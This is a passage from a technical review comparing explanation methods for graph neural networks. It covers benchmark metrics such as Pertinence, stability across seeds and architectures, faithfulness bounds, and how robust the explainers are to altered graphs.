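For Ana, the signed edge gradients rank Ben→Ana first. Deleting that edge lowers the margin from 1 to −2 and flips the prediction, so Effective Compactness is 1. Suppose a random order starts with one of the three edges that carry any information. In two cases out of three, it starts with Dan→Ben (leaving a margin of 0) or Cleo→Ana (leaving a margin of 3), and the explainer's ranking does better. In the third case, it also starts with Ben→Ana, and the metric counts the tie as a failure. On this single deletion, the best possible ranking therefore has a Pertinence of 0.67, and a random ranking would average 0.33 instead of 0.5.

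Features need a different procedure because the evaluator replaces their values instead of deleting them. The replacements come from a reference node that the network assigns to another class. This node is the medoid of its class, the member closest to all the others. The ranking lists each feature twice, once for the target node and once for all the other nodes in the computation graph together. The second entry is scored by the highest value among those nodes.

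Ana's ranking has four entries, and Input×Gradient puts her circle's taste for ball games first, with Ben's score of 2. If nobody around the reference person plays ball games, the replacement removes this taste from both Ben and Dan, and the margin falls to −2. Only the highest score in the circle counts for each feature, so Cleo's −2 for water sports is lost because Ben and Dan score 0. Feature Pertinence can therefore test which feature mattered in the neighbourhood, but not which neighbour's feature it was.

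### The scores for each mask

The table gives Pertinence for features and then for edges, averaged over datasets and both architectures.

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Link classification | Link regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.98 |
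| LRP | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.68 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.97 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.97 |
| Saliency | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.38 |

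In node classification, all six backward methods in the gradient family beat GNNExplainer on edges, but only Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients beat it on features. Nerini and colleagues recommend accepting an explainer only if its Pertinence is at least 0.6. GNNExplainer's feature mask meets this threshold in all four groups of tasks, but its edge mask does so only in link regression, with a score of exactly 0.60.

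Effective Compactness ranks the methods similarly for features. In node classification, the prediction flipped after an average of 25 feature replacements when features were ranked by Input×Gradient, 32 by GNNExplainer and 68 by Deconvolution. The metric hardly separates the methods for edges. Flipping the prediction took an average of 37 to 43 deletions for every explainer except GraphMask, with standard deviations above 22.

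In regression, the signed gradient methods rose to almost perfect scores on edges, while GNNExplainer's feature score fell from its classification level of 0.90 to 0.67 for nodes and from 0.76 to 0.60 for links. The near-perfect edge scores may be partly due to a weak random baseline. A film in the MovieLens graph has about 190 neighbours on average, and the graph stores 226,272 directed edges. If a film's computation graph covers most of those edges, 100 random deletions will usually miss every edge that leads directly into the film, and any method that finds a few useful edges will beat them.

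We can learn little about feature masks from link regression. Effective Compactness for features was between 48 and 51 for all eight explainers, with standard deviations of 52 or more. On a scale that ends at 100, such a spread means that some cases flipped after few replacements and others needed close to the maximum. Nerini and colleagues conclude that the regression networks rely mainly on edges, but warn that this may result from their synthetic data.

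### Why the same explainer does well on one mask and badly on the other

Nerini and colleagues give a doubtful explanation for the success of gradient methods. They attribute it to direct access to the network's weights, which they write that GNNExplainer and GraphMask lack, relying instead on random perturbations that add noise. But GNNExplainer trains its masks with gradients that pass through every layer of the network, and GraphMask reads the hidden states. Lack of access would also not explain GNNExplainer's 0.90 on features. The formulas behind the masks suggest a different explanation, though this is an inference that the benchmark did not test.

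For features, multiplying the derivative by the feature's value seems to be the decisive step. *GRAFT* (2026), which presents a method for auditing GNNs through their features, proves that in a network that is linear in its features, setting any group of features to zero lowers the output by exactly the sum of their Input×Gradient scores. Deleting features in descending order of score therefore lowers the output at least as fast as any other order.

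Saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution score a feature without multiplying by its value. In Cora, the features record which of 1,433 words occur in a paper, so a word with a weight of 3 that is absent from the paper ranks above a word with a weight of 1 that is present. Replacing the absent word's value usually swaps a 0 for another 0, which leaves the output unchanged. Replacing features in a random order often has no effect either, and the metric counts the tie as a failure. The same problem occurs in BA-Shapes, where each node's features are all zero except for one entry that identifies the node.

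GNNExplainer's feature mask escapes this problem if it multiplies the features. For a mask entry $F_{ik}$ at full strength, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial F_{ik}} = X_{ik}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial X_{ik}},$$

which is the Input×Gradient score. An absent word has no gradient, so only the penalties can move its entry.

Every existing edge has a weight of 1, so the multiplication changes nothing for edges, and Input×Gradient equals the plain edge gradient. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution differ from the plain gradient only at ReLU units. The regression networks in the benchmark use LeakyReLU instead, which lets a small part of each negative input through, so the special rule may never have applied. Consistent with this, all three methods have the same edge Pertinence as each other, and the same edge Effective Compactness, in both groups of regression tasks, down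 to the standard deviations. They probably do well on edges only because the plain gradient does.

Saliency's lower edge scores would then come from its missing signs. The attribution library Captum returns absolute values for Saliency by default, so Cleo's edge (−2) ranks above Dan's (1), even though deleting Cleo's edge raises Ana's margin. PyTorch Geometric's *captum_explainer* module offers Captum's versions of all the backward methods in the benchmark except LRP. Nerini and colleagues built their library on PyTorch Geometric, but they may not have used this module with its defaults.

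GNNExplainer's weak edge ranking is consistent with the finding of He, Rafiey and colleagues that its edge mask depends on the sign of the gradients but not their size. If a strong edge and a weak edge both end with mask values near 1, their order is nearly arbitrary, and Pertinence measures that order. The same weakness should matter less on sparse features, where separating present words from absent ones is enough to beat most random orders. This would also help explain the drop in regression, since the synthetic graph has 16 random features that are almost never zero.

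Other evaluations disagree about GNNExplainer's edges. On the eBay fraud graph, Amara and colleagues attributed GNNExplainer's lead to its separate masks for edges and features. Amara and colleagues later used GInX-Eval and found that GNNExplainer ranked edges well, while gradient methods ranked them poorly.

GraphMask did badly on both edge and feature masks. Its original version scores only edges, so the benchmark must use an extended one. Its gates are nearly binary, so they again give little information about how the edges it keeps rank against each other.

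### Run times and repeated runs

On one data-centre graphics card, most of the backward methods took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation. GNNExplainer took 0.9 to 2.7 seconds and GraphMask 3.4 to 12.4. Integrated Gradients took 0.7 to 1.3 seconds where the benchmark's main table lists its time. By these rounded figures, it was about 40 times slower than Input×Gradient, although Nerini and colleagues report a factor of 100. Its Pertinence was never more than 0.01 higher, so they recommend Input×Gradient as the default.

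The near-tie between these two methods may not hold for deeper networks. The GCNs in the benchmark have a single nonlinear step between their two layers, which limits the saturation that Integrated Gradients corrects.

To measure stability, the evaluator runs an explainer twice on the same input, scales both masks to length 1, and subtracts half the distance between them from 1. The backward methods are deterministic, so they scored 1.00. GNNExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.99 on both masks. GraphMask scored 0.96 to 0.97 on features and 0.80 to 0.89 on edges.

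Edges can change rank between runs even when the stability score is high. If one run gives two edges 0.50 and 0.52 and the next gives them 0.52 and 0.50, stability is 0.98 although their order has reversed. This may be how GNNExplainer scores 0.96 here even though Di Mauro and colleagues found that its rankings often correlate only weakly across runs.

### Ties, reference nodes and missing explainers

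Nerini and colleagues caution that a Pertinence below 0.5, such as GraphMask's 0.31 in link classification, doesn't prove that an explainer is worse than random, because ties count as failures. Ties affect every explainer's score, but they lower it most when the top-ranked items have no effect on the output. Giving half a point for a tie would be fairer. Ana's best ranking would then score 0.83 and a random one 0.5.

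The reference nodes cause a problem that affects only feature scores. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline measure a feature's contribution relative to an empty input, whereas the evaluator swaps in values from another node. If the reference paper contains a word that the target paper lacks, inserting the word can change the prediction, but both methods gave it a score of 0. Their high feature scores suggest that this seldom mattered. The medoid can also represent its class poorly. Nerini and colleagues note that if a class has several distinct clusters, its medoid may be far from the examples most similar to the target, in which case the replacements push the output in no consistent direction.

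Edge scores also depend on how the edge is removed. Deleting an edge from a GCN or GAT changes the weights of the remaining messages, while PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer masks messages after those weights are fixed. On a small graph with untrained networks, Di Mauro and colleagues found that the class score differed by up to 0.61 between the two operations for a GCN and 0.72 for GATv2. If the benchmark also took its edge gradients after the weights were fixed, those gradients have the same mismatch, so it would not explain why GNNExplainer trails them.

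The choice of explainers limits what the benchmark can show about families. Nerini and colleagues required each method to handle nodes and links, classification and regression, and both edge and feature masks, and to have an explicit open-source licence. These rules excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, among others, which left GNNExplainer and GraphMask as the only perturbation-based methods. Neither is the strongest candidate for edges. PGExplainer, for example, beat GNNExplainer on the bonds of the B-XAIC molecules. The criteria also favour general-purpose gradient methods, which can score any input for which a gradient exists, over methods designed for graphs.

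Other researchers can't rerun the benchmark because its code belongs to a company and is not public, though Nerini and colleagues offer selected snippets on request. The lack of public code matters most for GNNExplainer, whose masks depend on the number of training steps and the size penalty. The backward methods have fewer settings, so their scores would be easier to replicate independently.

Some of the networks were also weak. Those that predicted links in the GitHub graph were right only 60% to 62% of the time, and the GCN's $r^2$, the share of variation it accounts for, was 0.31 for links in the synthetic graph. Nerini and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their scores, because the scores compare an explanation with the network's behaviour, not with the true label. This is reasonable for judging faithfulness, but a weak network may use its inputs differently from a good one.

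### A comparison that changes only the features

*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares explainers by changing node features and leaving the graph intact. The paper's own method, APEX, computes Integrated Gradients exactly on PolyGIN, a GIN with each ReLU replaced by $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned. PolyGIN's output is therefore a polynomial in the node features, and each layer at most doubles its degree. With $L$ layers, the derivative along the path from baseline to input has degree at most $2^L - 1$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature with $2^{L-1}$ points integrates it exactly.

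With one layer, the derivative at a single point is enough. For $z = x + \theta x^2$ and a baseline of 0, the derivative at the midpoint $x/2$ is $1 + \theta x$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives the whole output, $x + \theta x^2$. The four-layer networks in the experiments needed eight points. On five datasets of molecules, sentences and graphs with planted house motifs, PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN's.

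Feng and colleagues scored the explanations by replacing the features of either the selected nodes or all the others with features shuffled from within the same graph, and averaging the network's output over ten shuffles. APEX had better Fid+ and Fid- than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and FlowX, which scores the flow of messages across layers. Because this comparison combined a new explainer with a new network, they also ran every method on the same PolyGIN. Ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 points then matched APEX almost exactly, while the other methods did not improve much and several got worse. Exact integration therefore saved computation but barely changed the ranking of the nodes.

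On features, Integrated Gradients did better than GNNExplainer in both studies. Not every gradient-based method did well, since Grad-CAM fell behind in one study and Saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution fell behind in the other. The size of the gap between Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer can't be compared across the studies, because they used different networks, tasks and scores. Nerini and colleagues found a small gap in node classification.

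The APEX comparison provides no evidence about edge masks. Feng and colleagues converted each edge mask to a set of nodes by taking the endpoints of its highest-scoring edges, and then changed only those nodes' features. Because every bond stays in place, the test doesn't measure whether a PGExplainer mask correctly marks the bonds of a ring. If the features record only the chemical element, shuffling them will often replace one carbon atom with another and change nothing.

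## Do the rankings hold for other architectures, repeated runs and altered graphs?

Most rankings of explainers come from one or two architectures, a single trained copy of each network, and unaltered graphs. When researchers vary any of these, the ranking often changes. Some explainers return different explanations when run twice on the same prediction.

### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

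The broadest test of architectures is by Longa and colleagues. Besides GCN, GIN and GAT, they trained five other networks:

- GraphSAGE, which averages the neighbours' states and gives the node's own state separate weights
- GraphConv, which does the same with a plain sum
- a Chebyshev network, whose layers each reach several hops
- Set2Set and MinCutPool, which use GCN layers but have more elaborate ways of condensing a whole graph into one vector

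They ran six gradient-based explainers, three perturbation-based ones (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX), CAM, PGM-Explainer, and RG-Explainer, which builds a subgraph step by step. They included no structure-based explainers. In the four graph tasks, the network had to detect a planted grid, detect a grid together with a house, count planted stars, or recognise the colour of a house. The two node tasks were BA-Shapes and a simplified version of Infection.

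Plausibility is the AUROC of the explanation against the planted pattern. Fidelity combines sufficiency and necessity on the graph tasks but measures only sufficiency on the node tasks. Longa and colleagues say that measuring only sufficiency favours larger explanations.

| | Graph classification | Node classification |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest architecture to explain | GCN | GraphSAGE (plausibility), GIN (fidelity) |
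| Hardest architecture to explain | GIN | Chebyshev network |
| Best explainer on average across architectures | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer |
| Best family | perturbation (plausibility), generation (fidelity) | gradient |
| Better mask | edges | nodes |

Almost nothing carries over between whole graphs and nodes. GIN is hard to explain on whole graphs but has the highest fidelity on nodes. The family averages also hide large differences between methods. GNNExplainer was the best method on nodes, but PGExplainer did so badly there that the perturbation family fell behind the gradient family. The generation family's average comes from only one method, RG-Explainer.

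### Why GIN looks hard to explain

Longa and colleagues call GIN's difficulty surprising and suggest that researchers developed most explainers on GCNs. Their own results give a further reason to doubt that GIN itself is the problem, because GraphConv produced the best explanations of any architecture on the graph tasks. Like GIN, GraphConv takes a plain sum over neighbours, and it differs from their GIN mainly in giving a node's own state separate weights.

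The table shows the plausibility of seven explainers on the grid task. A dash means there is no score, in some cases because the explainer gave all nodes nearly the same importance.

| Explainer | GCN | GIN | Chebyshev | Set2Set | MinCutPool | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Edge gradient | 0.95 | – | 0.84 | 0.32 | – | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients on edges | 0.53 | – | 0.84 | 0.21 | – | 0.98 |
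| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.33 | – | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| PGExplainer | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.77 | – |
| SubgraphX | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| RG-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.09 | – | 1.00 |

The two edge-gradient methods did very well on GraphConv but have no scores for GIN, presumably because the GIN code did not accept edge weights. Their absence can't be the only reason for GIN's lower scores, since GNNExplainer and SubgraphX also scored lower on GIN than on GraphConv.

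How a network condenses its node states into one vector also affects the explainers' scores. The GCN and Set2Set networks on this task differed only in this step and had the same message-passing layers and training settings. The edge gradient's score fell from 0.95 on the GCN network to 0.32 on the Set2Set network, and RG-Explainer's fell from 0.98 to 0.09.

A low score may also mean that the network learned something other than the planted pattern. In the grid task, one square is enough to tell the two classes apart, because the rest of the graph contains none. An explainer that marks one square may describe the network correctly and still miss most of the grid.

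### Which explainers travel best

SubgraphX is the only explainer in the table with a score for all six architectures. Its scores run from 0.65 to 0.90, and it did similarly well on the coloured houses (0.75 to 0.92). But on the star-counting task, its plausibility was between 0.37 and 0.53 for every architecture it could handle, which is about chance. The stars are separate shapes, while SubgraphX has to return one connected piece. It was also at chance on the two node tasks. It therefore works across architectures, but only for graph-level predictions that depend on one connected pattern.

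GNNExplainer's first place on the node tasks is less certain than it looks. On BA-Shapes, its plausibility ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. On Infection, its plausibility is exactly 0.50 wherever the detailed results include a score, which is hard to reconcile with its first place in the summary.

The summary rankings also keep only the best-explained class for each pair of network and explainer. For the Set2Set network on the coloured houses, PGExplainer scored 0.99 on green houses and 0.03 on blue ones. For MinCutPool, it scored 0.36 on green and 0.90 on blue. Longa and colleagues attribute such gaps to "laziness", meaning that a network learns to recognise one class and treats the other as the default. Neither colour is easier to learn, so which one a network learns to recognise may depend on chance in training. A user who needs explanations for both classes can't rely on the rankings.

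### Did the earlier finding hold?

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues compared CAM, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and other gradient-based methods, mostly on molecules, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020). They tried 195 configurations for each combination of architecture, method and task, and kept the most accurate 10%. CAM and Integrated Gradients located the correct atoms best, and nearly every method worked best on GCNs. They recommended CAM with a GCN, Integrated Gradients where CAM cannot be used, and Grad-CAM for graphs without informative features.

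GCN remained the easiest architecture to explain in Longa and colleagues' graph tasks, but not in their node tasks. CAM did not keep its lead, as it scored 0.84 for GCN on the grid task but 0.21 for GIN and 0.24 for the Chebyshev network, and below 0.1 for GCN on the coloured houses. Integrated Gradients on node features also did poorly on the grid task, scoring 0.36 for GCN. Grad-CAM was the best node-scoring explainer for GCN, GIN and Set2Set on the grid task, where all nodes have the same features, so the third recommendation held up best.

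The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested neither GIN nor any explainer that optimises a mask. They also added empty molecules with random labels to the training data so that the networks would give a neutral output for the Integrated Gradients baseline. Without this step, the baseline output may be arbitrary, which would distort the scores.

### Where the randomness enters

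Saliency, Distance and PageRank involve no random step, so they return identical scores every time they run on the same network and graph.

GNNExplainer usually starts from a random mask. Because its objective is not convex, the starting mask can determine the final one, for example which of two interchangeable edges it keeps. Fixing the starting mask would make the output repeatable, but the output would still depend on that mask, and repeated runs would no longer show this.

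Among the other perturbation-based methods, PGExplainer draws random initial weights and random subgraphs during training, but once trained it gives the same mask each time. SubgraphX samples combinations of nodes. Occlusion has no random step, so it is as repeatable as a gradient.

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters for perturbation-based explainers. The study ran each explainer with three random seeds on the same trained GCN and compared the ten highest-scoring edges from each run, using the Jaccard index (shared edges divided by all edges that either run chose). It also compared the GCN's explanations with those of a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE network. The table shows the results for GNNExplainer and RCExplainer, which trains one shared network to find edge sets that matter to the prediction and withstand small changes to the graph.

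| Dataset | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.37–0.42 |
| MUTAG | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.47–0.76 |
| IMDB-B (film casts) | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.81–0.85 |
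| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.49–0.53 |

GNNExplainer was the least stable method across seeds on most of the datasets. PGExplainer was between GNNExplainer and RCExplainer, with an overlap of 0.38 to 0.51 on Proteins, for example. GNNExplainer's overlap is nearly the same whether the seed or the architecture changes, so its masks can't show whether a GCN and a GIN rely on different edges. RCExplainer's masks can, because their overlap on Proteins falls from about 0.9 between seeds to about 0.4 between architectures, and most of that fall must come from the networks.

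The high overlaps for AIDS are partly due to its small graphs. The molecules have about 16 bonds on average, and two random sets of ten bonds out of 16 have an overlap of about 0.45. For IMDB-B, with about 97 edges per graph, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05.

These results are consistent with the high stability score that Nerini and colleagues gave GNNExplainer. Their score compares all the values in two masks, while the Jaccard index here compares only the top ten edges, which are what a reader usually sees.

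### Retraining the network

Gradient scores are repeatable only while the network stays the same. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied gradient attribution to four copies of a model that plans vehicle routes, each trained from a different seed. Two copies agreed on the most important node about half the time. Many nodes had similar scores, so small differences between the copies were enough to change the order. Agreement on the most important group of inputs was higher, between 63% and 99% depending on the model.

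Feature rankings show a similar spread. *GRAFT* compared the features selected for networks trained from different seeds and found a Jaccard overlap of 0.90 for a GCN on Cora, 1.00 for a GIN on Squirrel and 0.11 for a GAT on CiteSeer. Choosing the most frequent features gave an overlap of 1.00 in every case, but this is as uninformative as PageRank's perfect repeatability, because the method doesn't use the network.

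An explainer can correctly give different explanations for two trained copies of a network. If one copy relies on Ben's taste for ball games and the other on Dan's, faithful explanations of the two have to differ. To measure how much an explainer's score depends on the particular network, an evaluator has to retrain both the network and the explainer. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does this with ten seeds. It points out that earlier evaluations trained one network with a fixed seed and varied only the explainer's seed, so their error bars leave out the variation between networks.

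Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that attributions became less accurate in later training epochs, even when the network was not overfitting.

### Bounds on faithfulness and stability

An explanation should also stay much the same after small changes to the graph that don't affect the prediction. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, derive upper bounds on how badly an explainer can fail in this respect. They create altered copies of a node by adding a little noise to its features and rewiring a few of its edges. To measure unfaithfulness, they give the network only the features and edges that the explanation keeps, and average the change in its output over the node and its copies. Instability is the difference between the explanations for the node and for a copy.

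Their limit on unfaithfulness is a constant, which grows with the size of the network's weights, times the change in the node's embedding when the explanation drops the supposedly unimportant parts. For the plain gradient, the limit on instability is

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f \rVert_p \;\le\; \gamma\, \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert_p .$$

Here $x_u$ and $x_{u'}$ are the features of node $u$ and its altered copy, and $\gamma$ again grows with the weights. If $\gamma$ is 2, changing the features by 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.2. For GraphMask, the limit depends on how much the alteration changes the embeddings of the two nodes on an edge.

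A limit of this kind gives the worst case, and actual results may be better. It also needs a smooth activation function, although the theorem's stated condition is weaker. ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so moving a feature from −0.001 to 0.001 can switch a gradient on, and no fixed $\gamma$ covers such jumps. The proof of the faithfulness limit uses softplus, a smoothed ReLU.

### Nine methods against random baselines

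Agarwal and colleagues then measured both quantities for seven explainers and two random baselines on nine real datasets, keeping the top 25% of features or edges. The table shows the results for a credit graph and ogbn-arxiv, a citation network. Lower values are better.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, credit | Instability, credit | Unfaithfulness, arxiv | Instability, arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.098 | 0.426 | 0.529 | 0.375 |
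| Plain gradient | 0.092 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.359 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.528 | 0.372 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.374 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.283 | 0.156 | 0.413 | 0.270 |
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.378 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.364 | 0.338 | 0.381 |
| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.586 | 0.125 |

Random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of the nine datasets. Comparing the families, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that perturbation-based methods were the most faithful on average, surrogate methods were the most stable, and gradient-based methods did poorly on both measures.

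Much of the gap in faithfulness seems to come from the type of mask. On the credit graph, dropping random features does about five times as much damage as dropping random edges, so any method that scores features starts at a disadvantage. On both graphs, the plain gradient is about as good as random features and GNNExplainer is about as good as random edges, so neither family clearly beats its own baseline.

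Two unrelated masks that each keep 25% of the entries differ at any given entry with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is the chance level for the instability scores. GNNExplainer scores at that level on both graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, so do all the other explainers except PGM-Explainer and GraphMask, to within 0.02. The explainers may be that unstable, or the alterations may have been too large to test stability under small changes.

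GraphMask was the most stable method in both cases, but on ogbn-arxiv it was less faithful than random edges, so a method can produce stable masks that are consistently wrong.

### Added edges and deliberate changes

Kosan and colleagues added up to five random edges to each graph and compared the explanations before and after. Explanations from methods that train one shared network, such as RCExplainer and PGExplainer, changed less than those from methods that optimise a new mask for every graph, such as GNNExplainer. Explanations from every method changed more on the dense IMDB-B graphs, which have more edges to choose from.

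Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found a milder effect with molecules. They made 1,600 slightly altered molecules, and the accuracy of the gradient-based methods stayed the same on average, with CAM varying least. Their measure is less strict, because a method can reorder all the atoms outside the correct group without losing accuracy.

None of these tests includes structure-based explainers, although they can be unstable too. If Ana befriends Finn, who likes no sport and has no other friends, Finn adds nothing to any state in the network. Ana's margin therefore stays at 1 and the new edge has a gradient of 0, yet a distance-based explainer ranks the friendship with Finn level with the one with Ben.

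Deliberate changes to a graph can be worse than random ones. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that small deliberate changes can greatly alter the output of perturbation-based explainers while the prediction stays correct. So when someone else supplied the graph, an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the explanation can be trusted.

### An unreliable explainer or several good explanations

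A mask can change from run to run because the explainer failed to find the important edges or because the prediction has several equally good explanations. In the fraud detector, any three of the ten fraudulent neighbours bring the score to its maximum, so there are 120 explanations of equal size and quality. Two of them picked at random have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.20. An explainer that returned a different one each time would always be correct, but would look about as unstable as GNNExplainer on IMDB-B.

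Kosan and colleagues favour this second cause. They conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist, because the masks varied between seeds but their quality hardly did. They also found that removing an explanation often left the label unchanged, and that a network retrained on what remained could still predict well. These results fit redundant evidence, but they could also arise if the network treats one class as its default. Almost any subgraph then preserves the label, and even a useless mask has steady quality.

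Redundancy can't explain every failure. For example, GNNExplainer scores at chance level on the boron task from B-XAIC, where a single atom determines the label.

A user can separate the causes for a single prediction by running the explainer several times from different starting points and checking the masks against the network:

1. Run the network on each mask alone. If some masks preserve the prediction much better than others, the optimiser got stuck in the poor runs, and more steps or more restarts may help.
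2. Do the same with random masks of equal size. If those preserve the prediction as well, the test can't tell a good mask from a bad one.
3. Delete the edges of one mask from the full graph. If the prediction survives, the remaining edges are enough without them. If it collapses although another run chose entirely different edges, that other mask probably worked only because the masked graph was unlike the training data.

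Counting how often each edge appears over many runs also helps distinguish redundant evidence from random selection. If the evidence is redundant, each of the ten fraudulent neighbours would appear in about 30% of the three-edge masks and the innocent neighbours in almost none. An explainer that chose edges at random would include both kinds at similar rates.
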